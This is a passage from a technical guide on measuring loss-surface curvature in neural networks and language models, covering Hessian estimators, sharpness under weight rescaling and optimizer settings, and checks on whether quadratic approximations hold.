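In exact arithmetic, the vectors q₁, q₂, … are perpendicular. Rounding errors gradually make them less so, and Lanczos then lists the same eigenvalue more than once. These duplicates, called ghost eigenvalues, could mislead anyone who counts outliers. Making each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones prevents this, but it requires storing them. Fifty vectors for a 7-billion-weight model take 1.4 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Storing them in bfloat16 halves that. Granziol and Juarev found that doing so barely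 changed the spectrum on Pythia-160M, as long as the other arithmetic stayed in 32 bits.

An evaluator who needs many eigenvectors faces the same storage problem. In *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale Using Sketched Methods*, Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues (2025) recovered more than 1,000 eigenvalues and their eigenvectors from a compressed set of Hessian-vector products, for networks of over 10 million weights. They describe this as several orders of magnitude beyond earlier work, but the networks are still hundreds of times smaller than a 7-billion-weight language model.

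### Hutchinson's estimators for the trace and diagonal

Hutchinson's method estimates the trace of the Hessian H by averaging vᵀHv over random vectors v whose entries are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. vᵀHv is the sum of Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ over all pairs of weights. The terms with i = j add up to the trace because vᵢ² is always 1, and the other terms average to zero because vᵢvⱼ is equally likely to be 1 or −1.

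For the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 1), the vector v = (1, 1) gives Hv = (4, 2) and vᵀHv = 4 + 2 = 6. The vector v = (1, −1) gives Hv = (2, 0) and vᵀHv = 2. The mean of 6 and 2 is 4, which is the trace. The diagonal estimate multiplies each entry of Hv by the matching entry of v but doesn't add the products. This gives (4, 2) and (2, 0), whose mean is (3, 1), the true diagonal.

The same products also give the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which equals the average squared length of Hv. Here the squared lengths are 20 and 4, so the sum is 12. The sum is worth reporting beside the trace because it distinguishes a flat surface from a steep saddle. It is 19,801 for the earlier saddle with eigenvalues of 100 and −99, but 0.5 for the nearly flat surface with the same trace.

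In the example, the two sign vectors happen to average to exactly the right answer. A large network needs random samples, and the error shrinks only with the square root of their number. Some researchers draw the vectors' entries from a Gaussian distribution instead, which also works but usually gives noisier estimates. For the earlier network with a million weights, ten eigenvalues of 1,000 and the rest zero, one Gaussian vector estimates the trace with a typical error of 45 per cent. Averaging 750 of them cuts this to 1.6 per cent.

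Chopra and colleagues used 750 Gaussian vectors to estimate the trace for each layer of three CLIP models and found that the average curvature per weight differed more than tenfold between layers. They estimated all layers from the same products by taking each layer's portion of v and of Hv. This saves a great deal of compute but adds noise, because each layer's portion of Hv also contains curvature shared with other layers, which cancels only on average.

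### Critical sharpness

Computing critical sharpness requires no Hessian-vector products. It is two divided by the smallest step size at which moving along an update raises the loss. If the loss first rises at a step size of 0.004, the critical sharpness is 500.

The search first finds an interval containing the critical step, then narrows it. Suppose the first guess is 0.003. The loss there is lower than at the start, so the evaluator doubles the step to 0.006, where the loss is higher than at the start. The critical step must lie between the two, so the evaluator repeatedly halves the interval. The loss is higher at 0.0045, lower at 0.00375, higher at 0.004125 and lower at 0.0039375. The search then stops because the ends of the interval are within a sixteenth of each other, the tolerance Kalra and colleagues use. The midpoint is 0.00403, which gives a critical sharpness of 496 after six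 forward passes.

Kalra and colleagues typically needed five or six forward passes when they started the search from the previous measurement. A first measurement with a poor guess takes more, and neither count includes computing the update. The search uses only forward passes, so it works with FlashAttention and sharded weights. It also works when the loss is computed on different data than the update, as in their comparison of web text and maths.

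The search can go wrong in two ways. Doubling the step can jump over a place where the loss rises briefly and falls again. The update can also raise the loss from the start, as a noisy update near the end of fine-tuning may do. The critical step is then zero and the critical sharpness is infinite, so the search keeps halving the step until it reaches its limit of 40 iterations, and its output does not measure curvature.

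On a quadratic surface, when the update is the gradient, critical sharpness is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The weight on each eigenvalue is the squared component of the gradient along its eigenvector. Critical sharpness therefore can't exceed the largest eigenvalue, and the two are equal only if the gradient lies entirely along directions with that eigenvalue. For example, the Hessian of the loss ½(100a² + b²) has a largest eigenvalue of 100, but where the gradient is (1, 3), critical sharpness is (1 × 100 + 9 × 1)/10, or 10.9.

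On a real loss surface, the gap between critical sharpness and the largest eigenvalue can be even larger. Kalra and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the critical step reached 40 divided by the largest eigenvalue, making critical sharpness only a twentieth of that eigenvalue. A low critical sharpness therefore shows that the model can take a long step along one particular update without raising the loss, but the loss may still curve sharply in other directions.

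Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size, so the upper limit on critical sharpness becomes the largest eigenvalue of a rescaled Hessian, called the preconditioned Hessian. This limit is approximate because Adam also averages over past gradients. When Kalra and colleagues trained language models with about 100 million weights, critical sharpness followed this eigenvalue as the learning rate rose, plateaued and fell. Critical sharpness is therefore a reasonable substitute for the eigenvalue when tracking changes during a run, but its value under Adam isn't comparable with the largest eigenvalue of the ordinary Hessian.

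An evaluator who has only the released weights can approximately rebuild Adam's running estimates. For OLMo-2 7B, Kalra and colleagues did this by feeding the model 100 batches without changing its weights. They averaged the critical sharpness over the next 100 batches. Their batches were about 60 times smaller than those in the original training, so the rebuilt updates are noisier than the developer's, and the absolute sharpness values are less certain than the trend.

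### Spectra of models with up to 120 billion weights

Granziol and Juarev combined finite-difference products with Lanczos quadrature to estimate spectra for open language models, from Pythia-160M up to OpenAI's model of about 120 billion weights. Their evidence is strongest for the smaller models. For Pythia-160M, they tested several finite-difference step sizes, kept all the Lanczos vectors orthogonal and found isolated outliers in the spectrum. Using 30 times as much text made no meaningful difference to the spectrum, so a small sample may be enough when it resembles the training data.

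For Pythia-1.4B, the spectrum was fairly consistent for steps between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. Granziol and Juarev conclude that curvature measurements become more stable as models grow, but this conclusion rests on two model sizes from one family, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

The run on the 120-billion-weight model was much rougher. It used texts of 64 tokens, ten Lanczos steps, a single finite-difference step size of 10⁻⁴ and no correction to keep the vectors perpendicular. Granziol and Juarev see no obvious sign that low precision distorted the result, and ghost eigenvalues are unlikely with so few Lanczos steps. Rounding error in the products is a more serious concern. With that many weights, a step size of 10⁻⁴ changes a typical weight by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is smaller than the change in the Pythia-160M run that failed. Lanczos produces eigenvalues of both signs even when the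 products are mostly noise, so the very large negative eigenvalues in this spectrum may be partly an artefact. Repeating the run with larger finite-difference steps would test this.

### Gauss-Newton, Fisher and Kronecker-factored approximations

Many tools replace the Hessian with something cheaper or easier to invert, and each replacement leaves out part of the curvature.

| Approximation | How it works | What it omits |
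|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton | Treats the network's outputs as linear in its weights | The output-curvature term, and so all negative curvature |
| Fisher | Averages products of gradient entries, using labels drawn from the model's own predictions | The same as Gauss-Newton, which it equals for cross-entropy |
| Empirical Fisher | Does the same with the labels in the dataset | The link to curvature, unless the model's predictions match the data |
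| Kronecker-factored (K-FAC) | Summarizes each layer's Fisher matrix with two small matrices | The same as Fisher, plus curvature between layers and some within them |

The Fisher matrix and the empirical Fisher are easy to confuse, and they differ most for models that fit their data well. Suppose a model assigns probability p to the right answer to a yes-or-no question. The curvature of the loss with respect to the model's single output is p(1 − p). The Fisher matrix gives this value, but the empirical Fisher gives (1 − p)², which is 99 times too small at p = 0.99 (0.0001 instead of 0.0099) and nine times too large at p = 0.1.

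Chopra and colleagues use a similar shortcut to rank CLIP's layers by sharpness during training. They square each entry of a batch's average gradient and multiply by the batch size. With the dataset's own labels, the result depends on the slope of the loss as well as its curvature. They argue that it underestimates the Hessian but keeps the layers in the right order, and neither claim holds in general. The Gauss-Newton term is never negative, so it overestimates the curvature wherever the loss curves downward. It can also put the layers in the wrong order. If two layers have Gauss-Newton curvatures of 2 and 3, and the output-curvature term adds 2 to the first and nothing to the second, their true curvatures are 4 and 3.

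K-FAC uses the fact that, for one example, the gradient of a layer's weight matrix is the outer product of the layer's input vector and the gradient at its output. The layer's exact Fisher matrix averages over these two vectors jointly. K-FAC instead averages the outer product of each vector with itself, which gives two small matrices, and approximates the Fisher matrix by their Kronecker product. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, this replaces about 280 trillion numbers with 34 million. The eigenvalues of the approximation then take little computation, because each is an eigenvalue of one small matrix times an eigenvalue of the other.

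K-FAC's drawback is that it leaves out any relationship between inputs and gradients. If the squared input is 4 and the squared gradient is 1 on one example, and the values are swapped on another, the true average product is 4, but K-FAC multiplies the two averages, which are both 2.5, and gets 6.25. An extended version, EK-FAC, keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but re-estimates the size of the curvature along each. Granziol and Juarev note that Anthropic used EK-FAC in 2023 to estimate how individual training examples had influenced language models with billions of weights.

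Granziol and Juarev tested K-FAC's other omission, the curvature between layers. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector covering all layers, and then by the part of that vector belonging to one layer. If layers did not interact, the two results would agree within that layer. For a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen model on Wikipedia text, the average relative error was 0.94 and the cosine similarity was 0.31, where 1 would mean the same direction. These figures are consistent if the contributions from other layers point in unrelated directions, since a similarity of 0.31 would then imply an error of about 0.95. Most of the product in a typical layer therefore came from its interaction with other layers.

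In their code fine-tuning experiment, the error was 1.21 and the similarity was 0.004. Unrelated contributions from other layers can't easily explain an error above 1, but noise could. Two pure-noise vectors of equal length would have a similarity near zero and an error of about 1.41. The fine-tuned model may well have strong interactions between its layers, but the Qwen result is better evidence for them.

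### Errors to report

A curvature value needs an estimate of its error, and most of the checks cost little beyond the measurement itself.

- Batch noise: report the spread across separate samples of the probe data. Small samples also push the largest eigenvalue upwards on average. If one example has curvatures of 4 and 0 along two weights and another has 0 and 4, each has a largest eigenvalue of 4, but their average has 2. The trace has no such bias.
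- Number of random vectors: give the number and the spread of the individual estimates. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number.
- Convergence: report the length of Hv − λv for the final unit vector v and estimate λ. Some eigenvalue of H must lie within that distance of λ. In the power-iteration example, the estimate of 3.4 comes with a distance of 0.2, and its true error is 0.014.
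- Numerical precision: state the number format of the weights and gradients and, for finite differences, the range of steps over which the answer was stable. A further check is to take two random vectors u and v and compare uᵀHv with vᵀHu. They are equal for a true Hessian, so a large gap points to noise.
- Dropout: switch it off, or fix its random choices. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, so each pass sees a slightly different network. With finite differences, the two gradients then differ for reasons unrelated to the step, and dividing by 2ε magnifies the difference. Granziol and Juarev kept their model in training mode for the code fine-tuning experiment in order to measure the loss the optimizer sees. That is a legitimate choice, but if the model uses dropout, both gradients need the same random choices.

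## Making curvature values comparable between models

Even exact curvature measurements can mislead an evaluator comparing two models. The largest Hessian eigenvalue depends on the scale of the weights, the model's confidence and the learning rate during training, and all three can differ between models that make the same decisions.

### Rescaling weights without changing the function

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed how to make a trained network far sharper without changing what it computes. Its main argument is about networks with ReLU activations, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. If we multiply all the weights leading into a ReLU layer by 10, the layer's outputs grow tenfold, and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 cancels the change. The network still gives the same answer to every input, so its test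 error doesn't change, but its Hessian does.

The two-number adapter described earlier is the smallest example. Its output is w₁w₂, the target is 1 and the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Wherever the product is 1, the loss is zero and the Hessian has rows (w₂², 1) and (1, w₁²). Its eigenvalues are 0 and w₁² + w₂², so the largest is 2 at (1, 1), 100.01 at (10, 0.1) and just over a million at (1000, 0.001).

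Other summaries of curvature have the same problem. In this example, the trace is also w₁² + w₂². For ReLU networks with several hidden layers, Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling can push most of the nonzero eigenvalues above any chosen bound if the smallest layer has far fewer weights than there are nonzero eigenvalues. Measuring the volume of the low-loss region doesn't help either. In the example, that region extends endlessly along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 and has infinite area, so every minimum looks infinitely flat.

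Rescaling cannot take the largest eigenvalue below 2 in this network, because w₁² + w₂² is never less than 2w₁w₂. A low value is therefore harder to produce by rescaling than a high one. But the lower limit depends on the architecture. If the output is a product of L weights, the limit is L. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) uses this example to explain why the minimum sharpness of deep linear networks grows with their depth.

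These proofs show that sharp equivalents exist, but they don't show that training finds them. Two models fine-tuned briefly from the same base probably have weights of nearly the same scale, which an evaluator can check by comparing the lengths of matching rows and columns in their weight matrices. Scaling a set of weights by a factor α, as these proofs do, divides the curvature along them by α², so a 1 per cent difference in scale changes the curvature by only about 2 per cent.

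### Weight size and importance

Rescaling also complicates using derivatives to find which weights carry a mechanism. The derivative of w₁w₂ is w₂ with respect to w₁, and w₁ with respect to w₂. At w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, the derivative is 0.1 for the large weight and 10 for the small one. In a longer product, each weight's derivative is the product divided by that weight, so derivatives rank the weights in inverse order of size. Some critics consider this the worst possible ranking because they think a weight's contribution should be proportional to its size.

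The Hessian has the same problem. At (10, 0.1), its top eigenvector is proportional to (0.1, 10), so it lies almost entirely along the small weight, w₂. An evaluator who used that eigenvector to identify which weights the mechanism depends on would nearly ignore w₁, even though setting either weight to zero makes the output zero.

The criticism of derivatives is right, but it also applies to ranking weights by size, since rescaling to (0.1, 10) reverses that ranking too without changing the function. Multiplying each derivative by its weight gives w₁w₂ for both weights, which makes more sense for a product that needs both. The plain derivative still correctly predicts the effect of a small change of fixed size.

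### Adaptive sharpness

Adaptive sharpness likewise scales each perturbation to the size of the weight, so a weight of 10 moves a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. *ASAM* (2021) introduced adaptive sharpness as part of a training method, and Andriushchenko and colleagues use two versions of it for measurement.

- **Average case:** add Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ|wᵢ| to each weight wᵢ, and average the increase in loss.
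- **Worst case:** find the largest increase in loss among all changes δ for which the sum of (δᵢ/wᵢ)² is at most ρ². Another version limits each weight separately. With ρ = 0.002, for example, no weight can change by more than 0.2 per cent.

For small ρ, both versions amount to multiplying the Hessian entry for weights i and j by |wᵢ||wⱼ|. The average case is about ½ρ² times the trace of this scaled matrix. At a minimum of the loss, the sum-of-squares version of the worst case is about ½ρ² times the matrix's largest eigenvalue. For the two-weight network, every entry of the scaled matrix is 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so the largest eigenvalue is 2 at both points.

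Away from a minimum, worst-case adaptive sharpness still mostly reflects the slope. The slope term is ρ times the length of the gradient after multiplying each entry by the corresponding weight. Adaptive sharpness also excludes any weight that is exactly zero, because the perturbation there is zero. This affects pruned models and LoRA adapters at the start of training, when one of the two factors is usually all zeros.

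Other scalings besides |wᵢ| also cancel a rescaling, and they can rank models differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues study a linear model in which each effective weight is the product of two trainable numbers. With one choice of scaling, the average-case measure is proportional to the sum of the effective weights' sizes, and with another it is proportional to the sum of their squares. Suppose one solution has a single effective weight of 5, and another has three, of 2, 1.5 and 2.5. The first has the lower sum (5 against 6) but the higher sum of squares (25 against 12.5). Neither ranking depends on the scale of the trainable numbers, so an evaluator needs some other reason to prefer one.

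### Symmetries in transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, allow several kinds of rescaling. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that adaptive sharpness handles the main ones.

- **Normalization layers:** these layers standardize their inputs and then multiply them by learned gains. Multiplying the gains by a constant and dividing the next layer's weights by it changes nothing. The scale of a linear layer directly before a normalization layer has no effect either.
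- **Query and key matrices:** attention scores depend only on the product of these two matrices, so one can grow while the other shrinks.
- **Successive linear layers:** the rescaling is exact if the activation between them is ReLU. With GELU, a smooth alternative, it is only approximate. GELU turns 1 into 0.84, but doubling the input and halving the output gives 0.98.

The GELU case is less of a problem than it seems, because there is no reason to expect sharpness to stay the same if a rescaling changes the function.

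Adaptive sharpness does not account for rotations. Inside an attention head, the value matrix writes into a set of internal coordinates and the output matrix reads from them. Rotating the coordinates in one matrix and undoing the rotation in the other does not change the network's output. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses this freedom to suppress the extreme values that make a language model hard to store at low precision. In models with rotary position embeddings, which encode a word's position by rotating pairs of coordinates, the query and key matrices can be rotated only within each pair without changing the output.

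Suppose a model's output is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, the target is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Rotating both a = (1, 0) and b = (1, 0) by 45 degrees moves each to about (0.71, 0.71). The Hessian's largest eigenvalue stays at 2, because rotating the weights never changes the Hessian's eigenvalues, but the largest eigenvalue of the weight-scaled Hessian falls from 2 to 1. With 128 coordinates instead of two, a rotation could lower it to about 0.016. Ordinary sharpness is therefore unaffected by rotation but can change under rescaling, and the reverse is true of adaptive sharpness.

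Scaling perturbations to the length of the whole weight matrix, instead of to each entry, partly solves this problem. In this example, that gives 2 both before and after the rotation. It also cancels a rescaling of the whole matrix, but not rescalings that treat the coordinates differently. For two related models, another option is to rotate one to match the other before measuring curvature. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) computes such rotations for attention layers, although it uses them to transfer skills between models.

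A more complete solution treats all equivalent weight settings as a single point and defines flatness on the resulting space, called a quotient. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) does this for rescalings and for permutations of hidden units. Permutations only reorder the weights, so they change distances between models but not ordinary or adaptive sharpness. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites recent work arguing that transformers need such a construction because rescaling is only one of their symmetries.

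### Confidence and logit normalization

A model can also look flatter because it has become more confident. For example, a yes-or-no classifier might compute its score by multiplying the input by a single weight. As before, the curvature of the loss with respect to the score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right answer. With an input of 1 and a weight of 2, the margin (how far the score lies on the correct side of zero) is 2 and the curvature is about 0.105. Multiplying the weight by 5 raises the margin to 10 and lowers the curvature by a factor of about 2,300, to about 0.000045, without changing any of the classifier's decisions.

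Adaptive sharpness doesn't solve this. It multiplies the curvature by the square of the weight, which is now 25 times larger, but the result still falls by a factor of more than 90. Unlike the earlier rescalings, this change alters the function, because the model now gives different probabilities. The drop in curvature is therefore a real difference between the models for a claim about probabilities, but it is irrelevant to a claim about decisions.

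Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, observed this effect in a network trained to tell aeroplanes from cars. Near the end of training, its margins grew and its sharpness fell. Cohen and colleagues also computed the Gauss-Newton term without the factor p(1 − p), leaving a matrix that measures how strongly the weights affect the score. The largest eigenvalue of that matrix kept rising, so the score was becoming more sensitive to the weights even as the loss grew flatter. An evaluator who measured only sharpness would have missed this growing sensitivity. Extra passes through a fine-tuning dataset can have the same effect.

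Logit normalization is a partial remedy. Logits are the scores, one for each possible answer, that a classifier converts into probabilities. For each example, the evaluator divides the logits by their standard deviation across the answers before computing the loss. Logits of (2, 1, 0) and (10, 5, 0) both become about (2.45, 1.22, 0), so multiplying all the logits by a constant no longer changes the loss. Andriushchenko and colleagues add that normalization can make models with different training losses easier to compare.

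Normalization fails completely when there are only two possible answers. The normalized logits then always differ by exactly 2, so the loss is constant, with zero curvature, except where the decision flips. With more answers, training still didn't minimize the normalized loss, so its gradient at the final weights may be large even if the original loss had zero gradient there. Another problem with language models is that the standard deviation covers the whole vocabulary, so it probably depends mostly on the thousands of words that don't fit the context and only slightly on the few plausible ones.

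### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

Sharpness also depends on how a developer trained the model. Full-batch gradient descent tends to raise the largest eigenvalue to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The eigenvalue then hovers at or just above 2/η. Cohen and colleagues, who found this in a range of networks, call the rise "progressive sharpening" and the regime that follows the "edge of stability".

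On a quadratic surface, training would diverge above this threshold. In the experiments, the loss spiked briefly but kept falling over the long run, while the sharpness stayed near the threshold.

In the two-weight network, the learning rate limits how lopsided the weights can be. At a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200, so gradient descent can settle at (10, 0.1). At 0.5, the threshold is 4, and that solution is unstable even though it computes the same function as (1, 1).

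The effect can be large in real networks. With extremely small steps, the sharpness of a VGG image classifier rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. To stay below the threshold throughout, gradient descent would have needed a learning rate under about 0.0009 and more than 16,000 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, the threshold was 12.5 and training finished in 329 steps. Cohen and colleagues also lowered the learning rate partway through training a smaller network, which raised the threshold from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately started rising and stopped near the new threshold.

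Suppose one fine-tuned model has a sharpness of 200 and another has 400. If the first developer used full-batch gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01 and the second at 0.005, both models are exactly at the stability threshold, which is 2 divided by the learning rate. The difference in sharpness then reflects the learning rates and is not evidence about the fine-tuning data.

Not every training run reaches the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues found much less sharpening in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that progressive sharpening occurs only if sharpness starts below the level at which it would stabilize and the effective learning rate leaves room for it to rise. A short fine-tuning run at a low learning rate may end with sharpness well below the 2/η threshold, which would then be a poor guide to the model's sharpness.

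Most developers also train on small batches, where the largest eigenvalue doesn't always settle at a fixed value. Higher learning rates and smaller batches still tend to lower sharpness, but *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) warns that full-batch sharpness alone can be misleading in this setting.

### Adaptive optimizers and weight decay

The threshold depends on the optimizer as well as the learning rate. Momentum, which averages each update with earlier ones, raises the threshold. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step, lowers it. For Adam, the threshold applies to the preconditioned Hessian, which divides the curvature by Adam's running estimate of the gradient's size. The table gives the threshold for each method, with numerical values for a learning rate η of 0.01, a momentum setting β of 0.9 and a weight decay γ of 0.1.

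| Training method | Hessian | Threshold | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Ordinary | 2/η | 200 |
| With Polyak momentum | Ordinary | (2 + 2β)/η | 380 |
| With weight decay | Ordinary | 2/η − γ | 199.9 |
| Adam | Preconditioned | (2/η)(1 + β)/(1 − β) | 3,800 |
| Adam with weight decay | Preconditioned | (2/η − γ)(1 + β)/(1 − β) | 3,798.1 |

Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, confirmed the Adam threshold, which is 38/η at the usual momentum setting of 0.9, in several image classifiers. The largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian settled at this threshold, while the largest eigenvalue of the ordinary Hessian usually kept rising. This is possible because Adam adjusts its running estimates. If the curvature along a weight and the typical size of its gradient both double, the preconditioned curvature is unchanged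 and training stays stable. When they froze the running estimates, the largest eigenvalue of the ordinary Hessian mostly stopped rising too.

High ordinary sharpness in a model trained with Adam may therefore just mean that it trained for longer or that its developer chose Adam. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a VGG classifier was 40 times as sharp after training with an adaptive optimizer as after stochastic gradient descent. The preconditioned value is a better measure of how close training was to instability, but its scale comes from the optimizer's recent gradients, so it isn't a property of the finished model alone.

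Kalra and colleagues derived the two weight-decay thresholds. Weight decay's direct effect is tiny at ordinary settings, as the table shows, but its indirect effect can be larger because it changes the size of the weights. If it halves the weights of a linear layer directly before a normalization layer, the network computes the same function, but the curvature along those weights quadruples. Adaptive sharpness cancels this effect.

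### Evidence from language models

Kalra and colleagues measured the preconditioned sharpness of small GPT-style models during training on web text with Adam and weight decay. The sharpness fell while the learning rate rose, stayed at the threshold while the learning rate was constant, and rose again when the learning rate fell. Critical sharpness followed the same pattern but stayed somewhat below the threshold.

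For OLMo-2 7B, they measured only critical sharpness, which kept rising through pre-training on about 4 trillion tokens and a second stage on 50 billion tokens of more selective data. This is good evidence of progressive sharpening at 7 billion weights, but weaker evidence that training stayed at the edge of stability, because the comparisons with the threshold come from the smaller models.

Multiplying each model's sharpness by a single learning rate cannot correct for a schedule that lowers the rate to zero by the end of training. Developers often use such schedules, as in OLMo-2's second stage. As the rate approaches zero, the threshold grows without limit, and the final sharpness depends on how quickly the curvature could rise before the updates became too small to matter, so the whole schedule affects the result.

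Adaptive sharpness does not remove the influence of training settings either. It was linked to learning rate in the fine-tuned CLIP models, and Andriushchenko and colleagues found the same link in image classifiers trained from scratch. In another set of 56 image classifiers, adaptive sharpness with logit normalization separated the models into two groups, according to whether training had randomly switched off parts of the network. The groups did not correspond to differences in test error.

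Control models with the same training settings remain the best safeguard. An evaluator who has the fine-tuning data and the optimizer settings can also repeat the experiment in which Cohen and colleagues lowered the learning rate. The evaluator continues training two copies of the model, one at the original learning rate and one at a lower rate. If sharpness rises only in the copy trained at the lower rate, the original learning rate was probably keeping it low.

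## Checking whether the reading holds beyond the probed point

A second derivative describes how the loss curves at a single point, but most claims about fine-tuned models concern weight changes of a definite size. A thousand more training steps may move the weights far enough for the third and fourth derivatives to matter more than the second. An evaluator can check how far a curvature value holds by moving the weights and measuring the loss again, which takes only forward passes.

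### Measured loss against the quadratic prediction

For a unit direction v and a distance ρ, the quadratic prediction for the change in loss is ρgᵀv + ½ρ²vᵀHv. The radius test compares this prediction with the measured change at increasing distances, and the evaluator reports the distance at which the two first differ by more than a stated tolerance, such as 10 per cent. For example, if the loss along one direction is ½x² + x⁴, the slope at the probed point x = 0 is 0 and the curvature is 1.

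| Distance | Predicted increase | Measured increase | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0051 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0216 | 8% |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.1056 | 32% |

The prediction stays within 10 per cent up to a distance of about 0.22, so it would be a poor basis for a claim about further training that moves the weights by 0.4.

A rougher test compares the loss increase at different distances and doesn't need the Hessian. Doubling the distance multiplies a quadratic increase by 4 and a quartic one by 16. In the example, the increase grows by a factor of 4.2 from 0.1 to 0.2 and by 4.9 from 0.2 to 0.4. If the slope isn't zero, averaging over opposite steps removes its effect. The averaging also cancels the third-order term, which is a drawback when the claim is about one particular update. For the loss ½x² + x³, the average matches the quadratic prediction exactly at any distance, but at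 0.1 the loss is 0.006 on one side and 0.004 on the other.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, compared measured changes in the predictions of Pythia-1B, a base model with about a billion weights, with the changes a quadratic approximation predicts. They moved one attention head or feed-forward block at a time in random directions and measured the effect on a bracket-matching task using KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. When a typical weight moved by 2.5 per cent of the usual size for its matrix, the median gap between the measured and quadratic values was 0.04 per cent. For moves of up to about 20 per cent, a quadratic term plus a quartic one described the change well. At about 20 per cent, though, at least one random direction exceeded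 their limits on changed behaviour in about half of the cases.

This is good evidence that the quadratic approximation can hold over a useful distance in a language model. But random directions mostly measure average curvature, and only one component moved at a time. A fine-tuning update moves all the components together in a direction determined by training.

The quadratic approximation is much less accurate along the path of an optimizer at the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues interrupted the training of a small network at several points and continued gradient descent on the quadratic approximation of the loss. Before training reached the edge of stability, the loss followed almost the same course as in the real run. After that point, the quadratic version quickly diverged while real training kept making progress. The Hessian of a model whose training ended in this regime can therefore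 be a poor guide even to the effect of more of the same training.

*Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks* summarizes the gap in another way, by fitting a parabola to the true loss along each eigenvector and comparing the parabola's curvature with the eigenvalue. The paper does this over distances of up to 0.1 and then up to 1. An evaluator who reports a fitted curvature like this should state the range of the fit.

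Researchers assume that a curvature reading holds beyond the probed point more often than they check it. In *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning*, Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2023) observe that much of the work on continual learning, where networks learn one task after another, assumes that successive solutions lie close together, and that researchers often don't check this. If the solutions are not close, the quadratic approximation of the loss is not valid.

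### Kinks in ReLU networks

In a ReLU network, the pointwise Hessian can miss curvature that a finite step would reveal. ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1, and its second derivative is zero everywhere else. Changing the weights moves some examples' pre-activations across zero, which changes the slope of the loss.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and we evaluate it on 1,000 examples. Its output on each example is ReLU(w − b), where b differs between examples and its values are evenly spaced from −1 to 1. The loss is the average output, so its slope is the share of examples with b below w. The slope is about 0.5 at w = 0 and 0.55 at w = 0.1, so the average curvature between these points is about 0.5. But double backpropagation gives a curvature of exactly zero at almost every point.

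Finite differences of gradients detect the kinks reliably only if the step is long enough. In this example, a step of 0.1 gives about 0.5. A step of 0.0001 usually crosses no kink and gives zero, but about one time in ten it crosses one and gives 5. An exact Hessian-vector product and a finite difference can therefore disagree in a ReLU network without any numerical error.

In a realistic loss, the kinks affect only the output-curvature term, so they matter less on examples that the model fits almost perfectly. Smooth activations such as GELU have no kinks, but they can still bend within a narrow range if the weights feeding them are large, so the radius test is worth running on those networks too.

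### Degenerate minima

Both x⁴ and a constant function have a second derivative of zero at x = 0, but only the constant is flat. A loss of x⁴ stays below 0.0001 when |x| is less than 0.1, and a loss of x² does so when |x| is less than 0.01. A constant loss of zero stays below 0.0001 for every x. The data may therefore constrain a direction with a zero eigenvalue loosely or not at all.

Computing more of the Hessian doesn't help distinguish directions along which the loss is quartic from those along which it is constant. The Hessian's rank, the number of nonzero eigenvalues, is the same in either case, as Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. The radius test does distinguish them along a straight line, because a loss of x⁴ grows sixteenfold each time the distance doubles.

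Moving in a straight line can also miss a flat valley that bends. In the earlier two-weight network, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero everywhere on the curve w₁w₂ = 1. At (1, 1), the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue along the direction (1, −1). Moving a distance t in that direction changes the product to 1 − ½t², so the loss rises as t⁴/8. A quartic rise along a straight line may therefore come from a bending flat valley, and measuring the volume of the low-loss region is a way to check for one.

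### Estimating basin volume from eigenvalues

A basin is a connected region of weight space where the loss stays below a threshold T. If the loss is zero at the minimum and quadratic around it, the basin is an ellipsoid. The loss at distance x along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is ½λx², so it reaches the threshold at x = √(2T/λ). Multiplying these distances for all n eigenvectors gives the volume:

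V = Vₙ (2T)^(n/2) / √det(H)

Vₙ is the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, and det(H) is the product of the Hessian's eigenvalues. For eigenvalues of 100 and 1 and a threshold of 0.005, the basin is an ellipse that extends 0.01 from its center along one axis and 0.1 along the other, with an area of about 0.003.

This volume depends heavily on the small eigenvalues, which have little effect on the trace and none on the largest eigenvalue. Lowering the smaller eigenvalue from 1 to 0.01 changes the trace from 101 to 100.01 but makes the area ten times larger. If an eigenvalue is zero, the area is infinite. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the many eigenvalues near zero, which Lanczos resolves least accurately. Negative eigenvalues are a bigger problem, because the quadratic region is then not an ellipsoid.

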